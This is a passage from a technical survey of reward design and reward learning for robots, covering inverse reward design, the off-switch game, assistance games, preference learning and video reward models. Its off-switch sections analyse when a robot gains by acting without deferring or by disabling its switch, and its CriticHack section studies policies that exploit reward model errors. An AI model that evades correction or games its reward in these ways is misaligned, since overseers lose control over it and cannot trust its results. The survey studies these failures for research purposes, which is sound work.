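Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because what counts as zero reward can change which plan the robot chooses. In ordinary planning that choice of zero is arbitrary, since only differences in reward matter. In the example of the two hospital routes, suppose the weight could be either 0.5 or 2. If the robot scores trips relative to route A, then A scores 0 under either weight and B scores −1.5 or +3. B's worst case is −1.5, so the robot takes A. If it scores trips relative to B, then B scores 0 and A scores +1.5 or −3, so the robot takes B.

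Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried measuring rewards against the starting state, against average behaviour in the training environment, and against the range of trips available. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the test and training maps. They also found it much safer for the robot to pick the worst weights separately at each step than once for a whole trip. When it picks only once, a single sampled set of weights has to penalise every dangerous terrain, and a small sample may not contain such a set.

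### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. The outcome measured was how often a robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made lava detector, and the written reward put an arbitrary weight on it. The robot using inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava. A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors identified every square the same way in training, but in testing, one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The robot that took the written reward literally often went for these false targets, while the robot using inverse reward design headed for targets that both sensors identified as targets.

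The harder version had no lava detector. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer scored targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. One way to write this reward was to fit a linear formula that predicted the scores from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. With that reward, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. The other way was to train a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and to apply the scores to its labels. Every robot did worse with that reward. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and on a whole map it was quite likely to label at least one lava square a target. The method had to make its inferences from these labels, which had probably lost much of the evidence that lava looks unusual. This matters for the hospital robot, whose count of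 close passes also comes from a detector.

The researchers chose the written rewards in Lavaland themselves, so it tests the inference but not the assumption about designers. The rewards that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty give that assumption some support, because they worked much more often in the easy layout than in the hard one. But many of the experts made the same mistake of scoring situations relative to one another, while the formula treats errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model leaves out systematic bias, and that the method can't work if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the intended one.

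Their other objection to their own method is that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. If the strange square in the table were a pot of gold worth 10 points, the robot would still go around it and finish 12 points worse off. They expected the robot to do better if it used its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Separate rewards for separate places

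An engineer who tunes one reward for several buildings often fixes the robot's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment. They treat each one as a separate piece of evidence about a single intended reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

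The robot then plans with the average of the result.

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set reward weights for a gridworld and 60 to set them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a vase, a table and a person's head and torso. Each person did the task once with all the environments together and once with one environment at a time. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it much easier. In new environments, the resulting plans had 69.8% less *regret*, the intended reward lost compared with the best possible plan. Some of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the rewards people had written for all the environments at once, and separate rewards still did better.

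In follow-up studies, the advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants had an easier task than a real designer would, because they could see the path they were supposed to produce.

The formula assumes that the intended reward is the same everywhere, but it differs between the hospital's two wards. If the engineer writes a weight of 0.5 for one ward and 2 for the other, the single weight that best explains her two choices is 1, which is wrong for both.

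### Asking about choices that never came up

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) replace the one large choice of a reward with a series of small ones. In their example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She stops adjusting the reward once the assistant picks the flight she wants, a \$7 nonstop. Overnight flights never caused a problem, so her final reward ignores them, and the assistant books one the next time she flies.

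Inverse reward design would correctly infer that Alice's view of overnight flights is unknown, but couldn't find out what it is, because her written reward shows only which option she considers best. The active method asks her to choose between two rewards, neither of which leads to her favourite option. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. She chooses the second because saving \$2 isn't worth an overnight flight to her. A program selects each question based on how much information the answer is expected to give about the intended reward. He and Dragan later used much the same calculation to choose test environments.

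In tests with simulated designers, small questions beat the original method after as few as five answers, even when the program picked the questions at random. Picking questions for how much information they would provide improved the results further. Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tried the method on people, who may find it hard to choose between two rewards when both produce bad behaviour. They also suggest letting the designer set the weights of one or a few features with sliders. None of these questions can reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, so the robot would learn nothing about lava from Alice's answers about a map without it.

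These methods all aim to recover what the designer wanted when she wrote the reward. They leave doubt about weights that the training environment never tested, but the new infection-control rules changed a weight that environment had tested thoroughly. Starting from even odds, a robot using inverse reward design in the original building would be about 95% sure that the staff want a weight of 0.5, and it would keep taking route A. It needs evidence from the current staff to learn that they now want 2.

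### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot allows a 30% chance that the rules have raised the weight from 0.5 to 2. If it has to act now, route A is worth

$$0.7 \times (-5.5) + 0.3 \times (-10) = -6.85$$

and B is worth −7, so it takes A. If it could find out the weight first, it would take A when the weight is 0.5 and B when it is 2, for an average of

$$0.7 \times (-5.5) + 0.3 \times (-7) = -5.95$$

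A question is therefore worth up to 0.9 points, or 54 seconds of delay. Over 40 trips a day, one answer would be worth 36 points a day for as long as it stayed true. A question is worth most when the chance of the higher weight is one in three, which is where the two routes tie. If the robot is already sure of the weight, the question is worth nothing because the answer can't change what the robot does.

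If the nurse who answers is wrong 10% of the time, the value of her answer falls to about 0.7, and if she is wrong more than 46% of the time, the robot does best by ignoring her.

Worst-case planning can keep a robot out of lava, but it can also leave the robot with no reason to ask whether its caution is necessary. When the weight could be either 0.5 or 2, a worst-case planner takes B and is sure of −7. If it asks first, the answer may be 2, and then it also gets −7. Asking doesn't improve its worst case, so it won't accept even a second's delay to ask.

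### The off-switch game

In an *assistance game*, also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters. The robot has to use the person's behavior to infer what they want. A robot that plays well has reasons to ask questions, watch people and sometimes let them overrule it.

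Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study being overruled in the simplest possible form. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

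$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action exactly when its utility $U$ is at least 0. The robot's gain from letting the person decide is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the person switches the robot off, the action would have been harmful, so stopping does not set back the robot's objective.

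In the hospital example, suppose the robot's action is to take route A, and "off" means that a nurse sends it by route B instead. Route A is 1.5 points better than B if the weight is 0.5 and 3 points worse if it is 2. With a 30% chance of the higher weight, going ahead gains 0.15 points over B on average, while waiting for the nurse gains $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$. Waiting is better by 0.9 points, the same as the value of asking a question, because the nurse's decision reveals the same information as an answer would.

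*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to the user could be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that the user says yes, and the bookings the user approves are worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant still gains by asking, but only 0.5, so a small drawback to asking or a small risk of error could cancel the gain.

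### When waiting stops paying

A robot that asks a question can ignore a bad answer, but one that waits for a nurse's decision has to follow it. Suppose the robot sees only a 2% chance that the staff want the higher weight, and the nurse picks the wrong route 10% of the time. Going ahead is worth 1.41 points and waiting is worth about 1.32, so the robot does better by not giving her the chance to intervene. If the robot is certain which weight the staff want, waiting is worse than going ahead whenever the nurse has any chance of making a mistake.

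Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{correction})$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like power cuts. The second term should sometimes outweigh the first. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, for several models of human error, that if people make mistakes, a robot has to be uncertain for waiting to be worthwhile.

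Making the robot as unsure as possible about what the designer wants would make it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra doubt made it defer more and help less, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot's beliefs may also be wrong, as is likely after a reward shift, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that its incentive to defer can then disappear. A robot that settled on 0.5 in March and doesn't allow for change will treat the nurses' overrides in June as mistakes. If it kept watching, two overrides in a row would raise its 2% to about 62%, assuming the nurses' errors are independent, and it would switch to route B, but it won't see those overrides if it has stopped waiting for the nurses.

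Other assumptions matter too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, points out that the original game lasts one round and attaches no penalty to getting the person's feedback. Over many rounds, a robot that lets itself be switched off also gives up everything it could have done and learned later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information could disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

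The person may also know less than the robot about the situation. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is old-style or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

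| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user does best to say yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes does best to act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. The assistant could solve the problem in the table by telling the user which kind of code it had written, but a robot in a corridor may not have time to explain everything its sensors have detected.

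Neth questions whether robots will value learning. The standard proof that free information never lowers expected reward applies to agents that maximise that reward and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally turn information down. The worst-case planner showed a mild form of this when it assigned no value to asking the nurse.

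In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives instead of trying to derive deference from uncertainty. The objectives are combined so that the more important ones always take priority, and they include deferring to people, keeping the off switch available and earning the task reward. This design protects deference from a mistaken belief about the reward, but the agent will probably also defer when the person is wrong, as a toddler might be.

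### Assistance games with real players

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in settings with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

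A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed almost completely. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, and a search that used those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 27% of the house, and the player needed 158 building actions, down from 200 when working alone.

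Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the rest itself. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a model of how people build, based partly on recordings of only five people. A hospital robot would need a comparable model of how nurses react to it, and its reward would be much harder to define than a count of correct blocks. The plan also stays the same until the house is finished, so these results don't show how the assistant would cope with a player who changes their mind.

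Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let preferences change in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. They give efficient learning methods for both players, which together earn a total reward approaching at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The average shortfall from the 63% shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code in advance, it takes about 100 times as many.

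The hospital example doesn't meet two of their conditions. First, the assistant must learn the true reward at the end of every round, but the delivery robot never sees how much the staff minded a trip. Second, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, which excludes staff who find out what they want by working alongside the robot. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences respond to earlier rounds.

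### Whether there is a true reward to find

Inverse reward design and assistance games assume that an intended reward exists and somebody knows it, at least implicitly. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no such reward. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor confuses the two. Any reward the supervisor would approve sends the robot to the unsafe state, so they conclude that no single reward is right for both the supervisor's picture of the task and the real one.

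The example seems to depend on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be correct however the switches were wired. Still, people often reward the steps they expect to work, as in most of the driving papers, and a robot that recovers such a reward will also recover any mistaken belief behind it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot infer which states the person expects it to reach or avoid. The robot works out what its written reward would lead to in the world as the person imagines it. States that every best plan visits may be goals, and states that no best plan visits may be forbidden. The robot then looks for a plan that meets these expectations in the real world, and if it can't find one, it asks the person whether it needs to avoid particular states. On small grid maps, it needed between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on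 the map. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations per map. That version couldn't ask questions and skipped most of the inference, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps. The robot also started with an exact copy of the person's mistaken map, which a real robot would have to learn.

A more basic reason people may lack a complete reward is that their preferences are clear only in familiar situations, and what they say they want is a simplification that suits those situations. Suppose a robot asks a nurse how long a delay it should accept to avoid passing close to someone. She says half a minute, and when it asks if she is sure, she says yes. Her answer settles the question if she knows her full reward, but she was probably picturing an ordinary medicine round. She may not have thought about a robot carrying blood to an operating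 theatre, or one passing a patient who is learning to walk again.

Treating the nurse's answer as complete does little harm while the robot's work stays close to what she had in mind. As the work moves further from that, the robot should increasingly describe specific cases to her instead of only asking her to confirm the number. She won't have a preference about some of those cases until she has thought about them. The value of 0.9 points for a question was based on the assumption that she already had an answer.

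## Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

A nurse may not be able to say exactly how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a close pass, but may find it easy to pick which of two trips she prefers. She could also drive the robot to the ward herself, the way she thinks it should go. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from her demonstrations, and *preference-based reward learning* infers one from her choices between trips. With either method, the engineer no longer has to guess the weights, but someone usually still has to choose the features.

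### The noisily rational person

Both methods need an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The usual one, which inverse reward design also makes about designers, is that people are *noisily rational*: the higher an option's total reward, the more likely they are to pick it. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of a trip $\xi$, a person with weights $w$ demonstrates that trip with probability

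$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\Phi(\xi)\right)}{\sum_{\xi' \in C}\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\Phi(\xi')\right)}$$

The set $C$ contains every trip the person could have demonstrated, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. In a comparison, $C$ has only two members, and the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R_w(A) - R_w(B)]\right)}$$

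Suppose the delivery robot gives a 30% chance to a weight of 2 on close passes and a 70% chance to 0.5, and shows a nurse a video of each route. Let $\beta$ be 1. The probabilities are the same as for the engineer's choice of weight: the nurse prefers A with probability 0.82 if $w$ is 0.5 and 0.05 if $w$ is 2. Say she picks B. Then

$$P(w = 2 \mid B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.18} \approx 0.69$$

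That is above one in three, the probability at which the routes tie, so the robot switches to B. If she had picked A, the probability would have fallen from 30% to about 2%, and the robot would have stayed on A. Averaged over both answers, asking the question gains about 0.67 points a trip, compared with 0.9 if her answers were always right.

The formula implies that nurses' answers become much more reliable when the videos show more trips. If the robot shows four trips along A and four along B, the differences in reward grow from 1.5 and −3 points to 6 and −12, and a single answer is almost conclusive. Nurses probably don't become that much more reliable just by watching more trips.

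### What each kind of input offers

A demonstration carries more information than a comparison, because the person chose it over every other trajectory they could have produced, but it is also more likely to mislead. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that robot arms are hard to steer, so a demonstration may show what the controls allowed rather than what the person wanted. People also may not want a robot to copy them. Earlier research found that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do.

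Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to narrow down the weights roughly and comparisons to refine them. They tested it on simulated driving, a spacecraft landing and an arm reaching for a target. After one demonstration, 10 comparisons brought the robot as close to the true weights as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons, respectively, did without one. More demonstrations didn't always help, and on the arm task three were worse than one, probably because poor demonstrations made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

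Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the second system and thought its robot did the task better. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the tests than it had in training. This resembles the car that scores best by staying parked, but here the system learned the bad weight from demonstrations instead of a person writing it. Participants did not find the combined system easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

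Comparisons also avoid certain human errors. Someone who misjudges how a robot moves may demonstrate badly, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that this misjudgement doesn't matter when they compare two completed trips. It matters again if they see only the first part of each trip, because they have to imagine the rest. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models the person's beliefs along with the reward. In a small grid, its method recovered the same reward from two simulated people, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could move through walls.

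Combining demonstrations and comparisons takes more care when the reward is a neural network. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that a network trained first on demonstrations almost stopped learning when training switched to comparisons. Keeping the first network fixed and training a second one to correct it worked better.

### Choosing the next question

A standard rule is to ask the question that should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most, and He and Dragan also use this rule to choose test environments. The robot's 30% belief amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and asking about A and B should remove 0.42 bits.

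Palan and colleagues use a different rule. They look for a pair of trips where either answer would rule out a large share of the candidate weights. With the exact choice formula, this rule has a flaw: a choice between two identical trips is a coin toss whatever the weights are, and that gives it the highest possible score, 0.5, while A against B scores only 0.41. (The approximation in their two-trip version avoids this.)

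Both rules depend on what the robot believed before it asked. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who attended to only some features while teaching. For example, someone guiding an arm that carries coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The demonstrations then contain misleading evidence about distance to people, and a standard method wastes its first questions correcting for it.

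Before asking anything, their robot sorts the features into three groups: well taught, neglected and irrelevant to the task. It detects neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones barely affect the reward. The standard rule then selects trips that differ in the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

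Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes with a seven-jointed arm, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. They scored each learned reward by evaluating the trajectories it rated highest under the true reward. On average, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in one combination.

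In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. But the researchers told the participants what the robot should do and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the detection step or whether the method can learn a goal that a person chose themselves.

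Telling people which features to look at can also backfire. In the simulations with one neglected feature, scores with explanations peaked early and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how that feature trades off against the others. The delivery robot needs to learn that trade-off. A nurse who considers only close passes will probably pick B whether $w$ is 0.5 or 2, so her answer would raise the robot's 30% to only 34%.

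### Reward models that watch video

A neural network can replace the weighted sum, so nobody has to list the features. The latest reward models for robot arms take a video and a written instruction and return a score. Their developers intend them to work for tasks that were not in the training data.

Training such a model requires examples of failure, which robot datasets mostly lack. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures from a collection of about a million successful demonstrations. They kept a video but changed its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot seemed to stop halfway. With real failures from another dataset, this gave them about 45,000 training examples, each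 scored from 1 to 5.

On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, their larger model was off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

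Lee and colleagues also used the larger model to train a real arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The arm began with success rates of 5% and 10%. With rewards from a person it reached 75% and 90%, with RoboReward 50% and 80%, and with Gemini 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the ranking matches the one on the test examples.

A model's scores don't always agree with its own comparisons. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had a model score videos and compare them in pairs, and in about 20% of the pairs it ranked the video with the lower score higher. They trust the comparisons, which agree better with human judgements, and change the scores as little as possible to fit them. If the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best and their scores, in that order, are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the middle two both become 2.5,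 which rounds to 3. The resulting reward model's scores and comparisons agreed on 72% of test pairs, compared with 57% for a RoboReward model of the same size. Its rank correlation with human judgements was still only 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores.

### How policies exploit the errors

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three leading robot reward models and found that all of them scored unsafe behaviour, sloppy work and shortcuts that only look like success too highly. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can also change the reward for the same video. Such errors do more damage when a policy trains on the reward, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores well.

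Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this damage on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of three. Their main reward model came from *Robometer* (2026) and estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. They fine-tuned the same starting policy with several rewards, including the simulator's own record of whether the robot had done the task, and then tried the policies on a real arm:

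| Reward used for fine-tuning | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer looked good on both the success rate and the usual test of a reward model, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure. It scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was an arm opening the wrong drawer, however, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of other kinds, such as an arm that achieved very little, and those were easy to recognise.

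Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_0$. In theory, the best policy is then

$$\pi(\xi) \propto \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{r(\xi)/\lambda}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and everything together 0.32, which means that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received its group's average and $\lambda$ were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the model puts success on top.

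This suggests checking the reward before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, and seeing whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and cut it to zero in the other two.

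To fix this, they had the simulator return every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, then scored the altered images. The wrong drawer then looked the same however far the arm opened it, so opening it further didn't raise the score. This works only for training in simulation. The check has a more basic limit, since somebody has to think of a category such as opening the wrong drawer before they can count it.

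### A new policy on an old reward

Many preference-based methods train the reward and the policy together. The policy produces behaviour, people compare clips of it, the reward network learns from their answers, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers then usually report how well that policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch.

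In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons each time and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds. When it trained longer, the original policy performed better, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed worse. They suspect that a policy that soon runs well produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward network learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

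A gridworld with two rooms made the cause easier to see. The agent earned reward for staying in one room and rarely visited the other, so the reward network's predictions for the second room were unreliable, and some were higher than any real reward. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, some earning almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, probably because the networks' errors partly cancelled out.

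A simulated labeller answered all the comparisons using the true reward, so human error can't explain the failures. McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward which works only for the policy trained alongside it hardly counts as a learned reward. Such a reward would be of little use to a hospital that replaced its robot or had to retrain it because of a worn motor.

Later evidence is more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward and corrects it. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The paper recommends training both policies for the same amount of time, which would make training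 time part of the reward's specification.

### Wrong guesses about a person's options

The formula for demonstrations also requires the robot to know the set $C$ of trips the person could have made. Suppose a nurse drives the robot along route A because a cleaner has closed route B. If the robot's $C$ still includes B, it treats her drive as a choice of A over B and lowers its belief in the higher weight from 30% to about 2%. The belief should have stayed at 30%, because only A was open.

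Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. They sort such errors about a person's options into five classes, by whether the best option was really available to the person and by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the real one, and simulate each class in gridworlds with lava.

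When the best option was on both lists, the harm from leaving out some of the person's real options equaled the benefit from adding imaginary ones, so these errors were harmless on average. In the worst class of errors, the best option on the robot's list was one the person didn't have, and the list left out some options they did have. The average loss of reward was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list had the same imaginary option but left nothing out. In one case, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omitted the other bad route and included shorter ones with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long trips. Freedman and colleagues suggest including more options rather than fewer in the robot's list, since that makes the worst class less likely.

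Theorists have since examined the noisily rational model itself. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the inferred reward consistently became more accurate as the model of the person did, so the worst case may be uncommon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a method that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption, while the noisily rational model tolerates a fairly wide range of errors. In simulation, estimating $\beta$ from a person's answers instead of fixing it at 1 also helped when learning from comparisons.

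### People who disagree

Everything so far assumes one set of weights, which can't suit both a ward that wants 0.5 and one that wants 2. If both wards answer the question about A and B equally often, they will choose A about 43% of the time overall, and the single weight that best fits their answers is about 1.09. The robot will then take B everywhere, and you can't tell from the fitted weight that there were two groups.

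Learning a separate reward for each person is difficult because few people will label enough trips and somebody has to validate every policy before it goes into use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, note that US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons, which would be impractical to repeat for every wearer. They propose learning a handful of shared rewards instead. Users label short clips as good or bad, and the method assigns each user to the reward that best explains their labels, refits each reward to its users' labels, and repeats. Labels from users outside a group also get a small weight, so that a small group's reward doesn't depend only on a few noisy labels.

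The experiments used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking and running robots, with 50 or 100 labels per user. Three or five rewards satisfied users better than one shared reward or 30 separate ones, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The advantage mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The method has not yet been tested with real people or robots, and real users may not fall into such neat groups. The company deploying the robot also has to choose the number of groups.

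### Learned once and then frozen

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer asks the staff in March to compare A and B ten times, and they pick A eight times. She fits the reward to their choices, trains a policy on it and freezes both. The weight of 0.5 now comes from people who use the corridor, which is an improvement on her guess. But the weight is still fixed, as her guess was, so the robot will keep taking A when the infection-control rules change.

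Asking more questions doesn't fully solve this if the robot treats every answer, old or new, as evidence about one fixed $w$. If it began with even odds between 0.5 and 2, then after the ten answers from March the staff would have to choose B 12 times in a row before the robot changed route. Training a reward network further on only the new answers can cause the opposite problem. *FLoRA* (2025) shows that a network adapted this way may forget what it learned earlier, which could include wishes that the new rules didn't affect.

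## Updating the reward from corrections while the robot works

People keep giving a robot evidence about what they want after it starts work, by pushing an arm aside or sending the delivery robot down the other corridor. Robot arms traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, giving way for safety and returning to their original path once the person let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the push as information, reasoning that if someone had to intervene, the robot's reward wasn't quite right.

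In their example, an arm carries a coffee mug to a table, and the mug's owner pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. A conventional arm rises again as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing for the whole trip. An arm that updates its reward from her push keeps the mug low by itself.

### From a push to a new weight

The arm goes through the same loop whenever it feels a push:

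1. It senses the push as extra torque at its joints.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as a guess at the path the person would have liked.
3. It adds up the features along the planned path and along the bent one.
4. It shifts its weights towards the features of the bent path.
5. It plans again with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The second step is needed because a push lasts a moment, while the reward depends on the whole path. The bent path is

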